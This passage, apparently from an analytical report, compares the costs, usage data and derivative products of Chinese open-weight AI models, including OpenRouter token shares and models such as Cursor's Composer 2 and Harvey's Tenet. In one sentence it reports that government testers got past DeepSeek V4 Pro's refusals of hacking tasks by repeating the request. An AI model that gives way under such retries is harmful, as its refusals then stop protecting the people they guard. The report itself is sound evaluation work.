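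V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than an American model in the British test by AISI, but only modestly cheaper, and sometimes more expensive, in the American test by CAISI. The choice of comparison model explains much of the difference. AISI compared V4 Pro with a large Claude model of similar hacking ability, while CAISI compared it with the cheapest American model that was about as capable overall.

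The cost of a task also depends on when it is run. AISI's $1.19 works out at 1.2 cents per million tokens, below even the cached price in CAISI's May table, so DeepSeek must have cut its prices between that table and AISI's run. On 16 August it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. Even at five times the original cost, AISI's run would come to about $6.

### Are Chinese models always cheaper for the same result?

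Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task for each model on its Intelligence Index. For each test, it adds up the charges for new input, cached input, reasoning and answers, then divides by the number of tasks. It averages these costs using each test's weight in the index. Failed tasks count, so this is a cost per attempted task. The figures below are for the version of the index launched on 27 October 2026 and come from Artificial Analysis' launch results and its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). All are for maximum effort unless marked.

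| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | Anthropic | 35 | $0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |
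| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 28 | $0.58 |

Muse Ember, a small closed model that Meta launched in November, scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at less than a quarter of the cost. Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored higher and cost less. But Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists the model at DeepSeek's peak prices. At the off-peak rate, a task on the DeepSeek model would cost about $0.30, less than on Haiku but still twice as much as on Muse Ember.

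Haiku costs almost three times as much per task as Muse Ember, although both have the same prices for new input and output. Meta charges 60 per cent less for Muse Ember's cached input, and cached input makes up most of the cost in the agent tests. Muse Ember also generates about a third as many tokens as Haiku.

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison noted that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi's cost per task at $2.11, but it used the previous version of the index, so the figure does not belong in the table above. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task as Kimi, or about $5.90.

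Kimi is much cheaper per task than Opus 5.5 but probably more expensive than GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi cost $2.11 per task on the old version of the index, which is already more than Sol's $1.27, and it scores nine points lower than Sol. The new version costs more to run. The cost per task rose from about $5.90 to $10.04 for Opus 5.5 and from $0.26 to $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If Kimi's cost rose by a similar proportion, it would be between $3.60 and $4.90, about three to four times Sol's. Kimi and Sol have the same token prices for new input and output, so Kimi probably costs more because it uses more tokens. On the old index it generated 150 million, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

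Earlier in 2026 the Chinese models looked better on cost per task. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task and Claude Opus 4.8, which had a similar score, at $1.80. Later, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* gave the two models almost equal scores, 40 and 39, but DeepSeek cost $0.27 per task and the American Grok $1.04. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported in August that the older V4-Flash cost about three cents per task.

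Kimi K3 sometimes cost more per task than US models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* put Kimi K3 at $1.15 per task at low effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at $0.26. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)*, OpenAI's small model Luna scored 38 at $0.18 per task, while Kimi K3 at low effort scored 34. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, but did better work.

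Chinese models usually cost less than Anthropic's large models for the same result, but often not less than the cheaper models from OpenAI and Meta. Costs also differ greatly among Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis spent $3,658 to run its full index on Kimi K3 and $477 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though the DeepSeek model wrote almost twice as many tokens per task. Moonshot's price per million output tokens rose from $4 for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for K3, and is now $10 for K3.1 Pro.

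### Retries and human checking

Cost per attempt can be misleading when success rates differ, as they do in coding. The table below combines each model's success rate on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a maintainer would accept the code, with its average cost per task on the whole index. The results are rough because costs for FrontierCode alone are not available. The last column adds an assumed $10 for a person to check each attempt (ten minutes at $60 an hour).

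| Model | Accepted | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted solution | With $10 of checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 27% | $0.14 | $0.51 | $37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28% | $0.60 | $2.14 | $38 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42% | $0.96 | $2.29 | $26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | $10.04 | $21.83 | $44 |

GPT-6.1 Terra costs 60 per cent more per attempt than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 7 per cent more per accepted solution. When a person has to check the work, Terra is clearly cheaper, because fewer of its attempts are rejected. If checking costs more than about $14 per attempt, even Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper than the DeepSeek model. Where software can check the result, for instance by running reliable tests, the cheap models keep most of their cost advantage.

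Refusals can also raise the cost of a task. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A customer doing legitimate security work would pay for those extra attempts.

Many companies lack the records to make this kind of calculation. Franzen cites a July 2026 VentureBeat survey of 170 companies with more than 100 employees, in which only 47 per cent said they rigorously tracked what they spent on AI computing and what they got for it.

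### Other hosts and self-hosting

Most published costs for DeepSeek's models assume the prices of its own service, which means sending the data to DeepSeek. Other hosts charge different prices for the same weights. On 18 October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eleven providers for the model. One of them, Relace, charged $0.05 per million tokens for new input, a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price. But it charged $0.008 for cached input, more than DeepSeek does even at peak times. For an agent with 99 per cent of its input cached, the input would cost nearly twice as much at Relace as at DeepSeek off-peak.

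Providers can also differ in the prompt length they accept. InferenceNet, another cheap provider, accepted up to 262,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model supports. An agent on a long task could reach that limit, and its scaffold would then have to shorten the history, which loses information and invalidates the cache. AISI ran the open-weight models with other hosts but calculated their costs from the developers' prices, and it warns that real costs may vary.

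A company can also run the weights itself. It then pays no per-token fee, but it has to buy or rent machines and employ people to maintain them. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used to run V4 Pro, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need twelve of them just to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. The machines cost about the same whether they are busy or idle. If they are in use a tenth of the time, each token costs roughly ten times as much as at full load. Commercial hosts avoid much of this waste by sharing their machines among many customers.

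In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published in September, 27 per cent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge of using open models, 24 per cent named maintenance and updates, and 23 per cent named deployment and hosting. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production than those with closed models. The survey covers open models of every size and origin, so it doesn't show how much a large Chinese model costs to run, but it suggests that many companies would have to pay for more than hardware.

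## Usage records: routing data, company spending and downloads

No source records all use of AI models, and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines don't have to report it. Estimates of how widely businesses use Chinese models therefore rely on partial records: requests sent through a marketplace, payments by one finance company's customers, and downloads of model files. Chinese models dominate some of these records and barely appear in others.

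### What OpenRouter counts

The most detailed public record comes from OpenRouter, the marketplace that passes requests to different hosts. For each request, it logs the time, model, host, number of tokens and whether the model called a tool. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens from these logs, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

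OpenRouter assigns subject labels to a random sample of about 0.25 per cent of prompts, taken from customers who share data in return for a discount. The researchers used these labels to sort requests by subject and did not see the prompts themselves. The labelling software reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. An agent's prompt usually opens with the scaffold's standing instructions, so the label may describe the product better than the task.

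Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues give an average of 13 per cent, but they average the weekly shares, so a quiet week in 2024 counts as much as a busy one in 2025. The share is higher when calculated from total tokens. DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot together handled 23.3 trillion, about 18 per cent of the 127 trillion that OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports for the year to November 2025.

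Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* points out that OpenRouter's logs exclude requests sent directly to a developer, traffic on the big cloud platforms, models on a company's own machines, and consumer apps. The logs therefore don't count usage by a company that buys Claude from Anthropic or runs Qwen in its own data centre. Customers who use a marketplace probably compare prices and switch models more readily than most, which would raise the share of cheap open-weight models in the logs. Excluding self-hosted models would lower that share, but excluding large companies that buy directly from US developers probably raises it by more.

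### How the denominator changes the Chinese share

In February 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN used figures from OpenRouter alone to announce that Chinese models had passed US ones in "global token usage". *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (CGTN, 2026) gave about 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for American ones. Chinese models also accounted for 61 per cent of the tokens used by the ten most-used models on OpenRouter. Around the same time, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported this figure as their share of total token consumption, and many others repeated the number.

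The difference matters because much of OpenRouter's traffic goes to models outside the top ten. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, publishes country totals and a platform-wide total, so readers can compare the two shares. Its November country totals cover only the nine most-used models. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

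| | 7–13 September 2026 | 16–22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, trillion tokens | 61.2 | 111.2 |
| US models, trillion tokens | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| All OpenRouter traffic, trillion tokens | 127 | 210 |
| Chinese share of the Chinese and US totals | 74% | 85% |
| Chinese share of all traffic | 48% | 53% |

The 85 per cent figure is too high for November because it excludes 80 trillion tokens that went to less popular models. Some of those models were also Chinese, so the 53 per cent figure is too low. OpenRouter's annual study allows a better estimate. Open-weight models handled 73 per cent of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November. Seven Chinese developers accounted for 87 per cent of open-weight tokens over the last eight weeks of the study, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Multiplying these shares gives a Chinese share of 64 to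 68 per cent of all traffic.

Chinese models did not lead continuously after February. They were ahead in the first two weeks of March, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026), but Yicai counted the week to 22 November as their 30th consecutive week in the lead. The current run therefore began on 27 April, three days after the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and American models must have been ahead again at some point between mid-March and that date.

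The change came still later when measured by requests instead of tokens. Google's models received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August, Mozilla reported. But closed models still led in spending, with nearly three quarters of the customer total in 2026, according to OpenRouter. DeepSeek had 46 per cent of open-weight tokens over the year but 31 per cent of open-weight spending, which works out at roughly 8 per cent of all spending on the platform.

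### How much of the world's use passes through OpenRouter

OpenRouter probably carried less than 2 per cent of the world's tokens in March 2026. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund put its summer traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, nearly three times the March level, which implies about 3 trillion a day in March.

In the same month, people and companies in China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day, according to AI Directory, which cites the *Financial Times*. OpenAI's service for developers handled about 20 trillion a day. That figure follows from a comparison in another source. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host of open-weight models, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice OpenAI's volume at the end of March.

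OpenRouter's 3 trillion tokens are 1.8 per cent of these amounts combined. Its true share must have been smaller, since the sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google and every other provider outside China. The estimate is rough, because the Chinese total is second-hand and may be based on a different way of counting tokens.

OpenRouter has grown about twelvefold since then. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or 36 trillion a day. That would be about 15 per cent of the known total, including Fireworks, if nobody else had grown since the dates of those figures. Others almost certainly have, so 15 per cent is a generous upper limit. Shares on OpenRouter are good evidence of what its customers choose, but they are not shares of the world market.

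### What US businesses pay for

Ramp, a US company that manages business expenses, can see which of its customers pay for AI. Some pay for model-serving platforms, which sell access to open-weight models. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of customers that spent money on AI paid for one of these platforms, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Nolan (2026) in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Anthropic's share in the same data was 43.5 per cent and OpenAI's was 39.7 per cent.

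The 6.1 per cent figure is an imprecise measure of how many businesses use Chinese models. It includes some customers that run only American or European open-weight models. It misses businesses that get Kimi or Qwen through their general cloud bill or run the weights themselves. It also misses businesses that buy an agent product from an American software company that uses a Chinese model underneath, because Ramp would record a payment to the software company. For agent products, this last gap is probably the largest.

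Ramp's percentages count every business equally, so a firm that pays $20 a month for a trial counts as much as one that pays $200,000. OpenRouter counts tokens, so a few customers with busy agents can outweigh thousands of others. Chinese models could therefore have most of the tokens on OpenRouter while only a small minority of US businesses pay for the platforms that offer them.

Low prices widen the difference between Chinese models' share of tokens and their share of spending. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 33 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used for writing software, according to 爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5 per cent of the tokens but accounted for 27 per cent of the spending. Customers paid an average of about 2 cents per million tokens for the DeepSeek model and 59 cents for Opus. At those rates, the DeepSeek model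 accounted for only about 9 per cent of the spending.

Company revenues differ even more. DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, Nolan reports. In August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, which is over 500 times DeepSeek's average rate. The gap is partly because other hosts can sell access to DeepSeek's open-weight models. 爱范儿 counts 50 such hosts for V4.1 Flash alone.

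Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open-weight models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. On OpenRouter, however, Anthropic's share of spending on coding, its strongest field, fell from 76 per cent in January to 39 per cent in November. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together reached 34 per cent, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. OpenRouter customers now spend substantial sums on Chinese models, so low prices alone cannot explain the models' share of tokens.

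Surveys give different results again because they count any use, so a developer who tried one small open model counts the same as one who built a whole product on Kimi. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both.

### Downloads and derivative models

Hugging Face publishes download counts for the models on its site. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family by September 2025 and passed a billion downloads by January 2026. It also reports that more than 200,000 models are derived from Qwen, and that 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models started from Chinese weights. It puts Chinese models at 17.1 per cent of downloads and American models at 15.8 per cent. BestHub is a secondary source, so these figures deserve less confidence than OpenRouter's.

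Download counts are a poor measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and answer millions of requests with it. A company's test system may download the same files every time it starts, adding thousands of downloads but no users. Small models also get more downloads because, unlike Kimi K3, they run on ordinary computers.

Counts of derivative models have similar faults. Many derivatives are compressed copies, or experiments that their makers soon abandoned. A law firm or bank that trains Qwen on its own documents and keeps the resulting model private adds nothing to the count, even if its whole staff uses it every day.

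Developers also rank differently in downloads and routing data. Qwen led in downloads in 2025, but on OpenRouter it handled 5.6 trillion tokens in the year to November, compared with DeepSeek's 14.4 trillion. No Qwen model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter in the week to 7 December 2026, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Aubakirova and colleagues note that users most often run small models themselves, where marketplaces can't record the use. Much of Qwen's use may therefore be missing from OpenRouter's data.

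### Agents in the routing data

Programming grew from about 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November. Closed models, especially Claude, handled most of this work. Among Chinese open-weight models, programming and technology made up 39 per cent of tokens and roleplay 33 per cent. Programming made up 40 to 60 per cent of Qwen's tokens, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's first place among open-weight developers in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that companies were building agents on its models.

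The 2026 study measures agents more directly. OpenRouter scores each API key, the credential a program uses to send requests, from 0 to 1. The score is based on seven signals, including how often the model calls tools, how quickly requests follow each other and how many turns a conversation has. Keys that score at least 0.5 count as agents and keys below 0.25 as humans. The score describes only behaviour, so a person may be closely watching a key classed as an agent.

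| | Agent keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median time between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

These figures are for October 2026. Agent keys accounted for 19 per cent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. That month they accounted for 54 per cent of spending but only 21 per cent of requests.

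Token counts exaggerate the growth in work done, because a scaffold resends the history at every step. If each turn adds n tokens, a conversation of 6 turns uses 21n input tokens, and an agent's conversation of 112 turns uses 6,328n. The agent's conversation has 19 times as many turns but about 300 times as many tokens. Because agents produce most of the tokens, a model that is popular for long agent tasks will rank far above one that answers many more short questions when models are ranked by token count.

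OpenRouter's published figures do not divide agent traffic by the model developer's country, but they imply a minimum for the Chinese share. In November, agents sent 79 per cent of tokens, and Chinese models handled at least about 64 per cent of all tokens. Even if every non-agent token had gone to a Chinese model, at least 43 per cent of all tokens would have been agent traffic handled by Chinese models, which is more than half of agent traffic. Chinese open-weight models are therefore a common choice for agents on OpenRouter, though their share may differ elsewhere.

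Leadership among the Chinese developers has changed quickly. The table gives tokens in trillions over periods of different lengths, so the figures are better compared within a column than across columns. The February figures are from CGTN and cover one model per developer, while the December figures cover only models in OpenRouter's top ten.

| Developer | November 2024 to November 2025 | One week in February 2026 | 30 days to 7 December 2026 |
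|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 0.8 | 388 |
| Z.ai | 1.2 | over 0.6 | 68 |
| Moonshot AI | 0.9 | over 0.6 | 18.5 |
| MiniMax | 1.3 | 1.7 | 18.3 |

MiniMax had the most-used model in February, and Gülen attributes its surge to coding. In March it passed DeepSeek, whose share of open-weight tokens fell to 17 per cent. DeepSeek recovered after it released V4 Flash in late April and had 65 per cent by November. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro handles far fewer tokens than DeepSeek's models, but its tokens cost much more, so Moonshot matters more in the spending figures than in the rankings.

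A few products and models can move these numbers sharply. In March the agent OpenClaw used 4.97 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter, out of roughly 20 trillion on the whole platform. OpenRouter lists only apps that agree to tracking, so other large users may be missing. In the week to 7 December, token use fell 28 per cent for the latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 65 per cent for Tencent's Hy4 flash. The combined drop of about 46 trillion tokens was more than Claude Opus 5.5 handled in the whole preceding month. Chinese models still had 85 per cent of the top ten's tokens, but a single week's ranking is a poor guide to which models companies have settled on.

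### Use by country

OpenRouter assigns customers to countries by billing address, which can misplace usage when a multinational pays for all its offices from one country. In 2025 more than half of its use came from outside the United States, and Asia's share of spending rose from about 13 to 31 per cent. These figures cover every model on the platform, so they do not show where the users of Chinese models are.

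English made up 83 per cent of tokens in 2025 and simplified Chinese 5 per cent. Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than 5 per cent of tokens, so much of their use must have been in languages other than Chinese. Some of those users may still be in China, writing code and instructions in English. But American companies are also among the customers. OpenRouter's chief operating officer has said that Chinese models are over-represented in US companies' agent workflows, according to Yang.

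Most use inside China never reaches OpenRouter. According to AI Directory, daily use in China was 140 trillion tokens in March 2026. That was about 50 times OpenRouter's traffic at the time, and up from about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. Domestic models must account for nearly all of this use, because the main US developers do not serve mainland China. Chinese models therefore have an enormous home market, but the total includes closed models as well as open-weight ones, and chatbots as well as agents, so it does not show how much of that market consists of agent products.

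Mozilla's survey provides the best regional comparison outside China. More developers used open models than closed ones in every region except South America and Western Europe. Some samples are small, with only 39 developers in Oceania and 98 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet states. The survey also counts Llama and Mistral as open models, along with Qwen and DeepSeek, so a region with a high figure may make little use of Chinese models.

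## Named agent products built on Chinese models

Token counts show how heavily customers use Chinese models, but not in which products. Some companies have disclosed which models their products use, and outsiders have identified the models in other products. In most documented cases, an American software company took a Chinese open-weight model, trained it further and renamed it.

| Product or use | Company | Base model | Further training | Who named the base, and when |
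|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | more pre-training on code, then reinforcement learning | outsiders, then Moonshot and Cursor, March 2026 |
| SWE-1.7 | Cognition | Kimi K2.7 | reinforcement learning | Cognition, July 2026 |
| SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 | Cognition | Kimi K3 | reinforcement learning | Cognition, September and November 2026 |
| Tenet (research preview) | Harvey | Kimi K3 | reinforcement learning on legal tasks | Harvey, August 2026 |
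| Default models for engineers | Coinbase | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 | none mentioned | Coinbase's chief executive, June 2026 |

### Harvey's legal model

Harvey sells AI software to law firms. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that for years Harvey sent the firms' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Harvey introduced its own model, Tenet, on 20 August 2026, according to Moonshot's product site, Kimi. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes Tenet as a version of Kimi K3 that Harvey and the American hosting company Fireworks AI trained further for long legal tasks.

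Tenet started from Chinese weights and was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted towards whatever scored well. Harvey prepared about 1,750 practice tasks. Each has a short request of the kind a law firm partner might send, a folder of documents, and a marking scheme with about 50 pass-or-fail criteria on average. The model searches the folder and drafts the work. Kimi K2.6, an older Chinese model that Harvey chose as the marker, then scores the draft.

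The model made eight attempts at each task. If attempt *i* earns reward rᵢ, the group's average reward is r̄ and its spread is s, then the training signal for that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s.

Attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Dividing by the spread can amplify noise in the marking. In a group of two, rewards of 0.70 and 0.72 give the same signals, −1 and +1, as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, though the smaller difference may be only noise. Harvey dealt with this by marking near-ties again. Cursor left out the division when it trained Composer 2.

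Harvey used no customer data to train Tenet. It kept K3's original weights and used a technique called LoRA to train a much smaller set of additional weights, on about 150 Nvidia chips over two months. The rewards covered the quality and length of legal work. K3's default behaviour on other subjects, such as Chinese politics, probably carried over to Tenet with little change.

On Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, a model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 10 to 19 per cent. On the held-out contract set, which has only 50 tasks, the gain was 2 points, or one task.

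Harvey also tested Tenet on APEX Agents, a test from the data company Mercor. It ran Tenet in its own scaffold and compared the result with scores Mercor had published for other models. In the same scaffold, the score of K3 without Harvey's training rose from 58.8 to 67.5 per cent, so up to about nine points of Tenet's lead over K3 may come from the scaffold rather than the training.

Harvey also trained other Chinese models for individual features. Further training raised the share of criteria that GLM-5.2 met on company-acquisition reviews from 46 to 60 per cent. One such task can involve 80 million tokens of documents. A second trained version of GLM-5.2 fills in tables from up to 10,000 documents, at about a tenth of the cost per cell of the strongest competing models. For a third feature, Harvey and a partner trained a small Qwen model on a synthetic law firm's files so that its weights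 store some of the firm's knowledge. A real firm would have good reason to want control over such weights, because anyone who obtained them might be able to extract confidential information.

Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and lists moving the work into production among its next steps. The Next Web made a stronger claim, that Harvey had put Chinese weights "underneath privileged client work".

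### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American maker of coding software, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without saying it was built on Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn found out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that lets users read the requests their software sends, and saw the model's identifier in plain text. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* credits Moonshot employees with the discovery instead.

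Moonshot confirmed the link on 20 March in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor then published the details in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). It had chosen K2.5 after comparing how efficiently candidate models ran, what they knew about programming, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code and tracked a program's state.

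Cursor changed its base model more than Harvey did. It first continued K2.5's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, on a large dataset of mostly code. It then updated all of the model's weights through reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Fireworks ran the model during reinforcement learning on computers in the United States and Europe.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, developer's figure | Composer 2 |
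|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, gaining 25 points on a test Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored less than a point above what Moonshot reported for the original model. Cursor argues that public tests poorly reflect real coding, partly because their task descriptions are unusually complete. That may be right, but Cursor also trained the model in the scaffold it used for CursorBench. The CursorBench gain is therefore good evidence that Composer 2 works better inside Cursor, but weaker evidence that it codes better elsewhere.

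Cursor had disclosed just as little about the first Composer in 2025. Willison noted at the time that Cursor researcher Sasha Rush avoided questions about whether the company had started from someone else's open weights. After the discovery in March 2026, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanked the team behind it. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Composer 2.5 uses the same base, and Cursor has become Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent.

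### Cognition's coding models

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has confirmed building models on Kimi but not on GLM, though it has often been said to use GLM as a base. When it launched SWE-1.5 in 2025, Cognition said it had used "a leading open-source base model" but did not name it. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) says the SWE-1.6 preview used the same pre-trained model, again without naming it. Devin does offer GLM-5.2 by name. *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (Cognition, 2026) announced both models as options for users in June 2026.

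SWE-1.7 was the first model whose base Cognition named. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had trained it from Kimi K2.7 and that the American chip company Cerebras was running it for Devin's users. It scored 42 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own test, compared with 30 per cent for Kimi K2.7.

Its successor, SWE-2, started from Kimi K3. Moonshot had already trained K3 heavily with reinforcement learning for agent work, so there was less room for further improvement. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of about 5 or 6 points on many tests.

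In November Cognition released SWE-2.1, which, like Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1, started from K3. The scores below are percentages from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026).

| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 12.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 34.5 |

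Cognition's version of Kimi K3 is twice as good as Moonshot's at writing acceptable code, by Cognition's own measure, but Moonshot's is better at command-line work. A buyer therefore can't infer much about what a product can do just from knowing that it is based on Kimi K3.

Cognition says much of its coding improvement came from training for general intelligence and long tasks, and that hacking ability rose as well. SWE-2.1 scored 80 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 32 per cent for the original K3 in the government tests in July. The comparison is rough because the setups may have differed. Even so, a government test of the weights Moonshot published would have badly underestimated what another company could get out of them four months later. Moonshot's decision to leave hacking data out of K3.1 Pro's training could not prevent this, because K3 was already public.

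### Companies that switched without retraining

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on 26 June 2026 about how his company was controlling its AI costs, according to Trivium China's *US tech firms is cost-optimizing AI spend with Chinese models* (2026). The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reported that Coinbase now ran on models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, used more tokens than ever and paid half as much.

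In his own post, quoted in EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*, Armstrong said more cautiously that the company was "experimenting with defaulting" to these models. Engineers get them unless they choose another, and Coinbase still encourages engineers to pick the best model for the task. This is use by Coinbase's own staff, so it does not show that customers deal with a Chinese model. Cheaper defaults were the first of five measures, and the other four may account for part of the saving.

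The Decoder also reports that Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, had moved to DeepSeek V4, and that the data company Snowflake was testing Chinese models. Lindy is the only one of these cases that involves DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek has a large lead on OpenRouter. None of them involves MiniMax.

These cases are not a representative sample. Companies have a reason to publicise a successful new model or a large saving, and less reason to mention a Chinese base that might worry customers. They also launch the derivative models they train, but may not announce a change of settings to use DeepSeek. The cases establish that well-funded American companies build on Chinese weights, and document their reasons, but counting them would be a poor way to estimate how common the practice is.

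### What buyers can find out

Devin's customers can see the names Kimi and GLM when they choose a model, but those who choose SWE-2.1 have to read Cognition's announcement to learn that it is built on Kimi K3. Buyers of SWE-1.5, and of Composer 2 at launch, could not find out from the company which base model the product used.

Fynn's method works only if the product maker leaves the model's original identifier in traffic that the user can inspect. A company can rename the model or add the identifier on its own servers, where customers can't see it. Finding "Kimi" in a request is therefore strong evidence that the product is built on Kimi, but its absence does little to rule Kimi out.

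Licences are of limited help in identifying which products use Chinese models. Moonshot's original licence for Kimi K2 required large products to display the model's name, but a company can negotiate different terms. In its statement on Composer 2, Moonshot described Cursor's use as authorised and did not mention any requirement to display the name. Outsiders cannot tell from this what the two companies had agreed.

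The K3 licence permits derivative models. The Next Web points out that Harvey's revenue is running at more than $350 million a year, far above the level at which the licence can require a separate agreement with Moonshot. But the requirement covers only businesses that sell access to models, and it is debatable whether Harvey's legal software counts. It applies more clearly to a host such as Fireworks. Even when a company needs an agreement with Moonshot, its customers may not be told anything.

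### The companies' reasons and the objections

Price is the most common reason for building agent products on Chinese models. According to The Decoder, Composer 2 launched at $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Harvey trained Tenet to prefer the approach that used fewer tokens when two worked equally well, and said this kept costs stable as results improved.

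Building on open weights also makes Cursor and Harvey less dependent on suppliers that compete with them. Cursor buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their own coding agents and can undercut it. Harvey is in a similar position, and OpenAI is also one of its investors.

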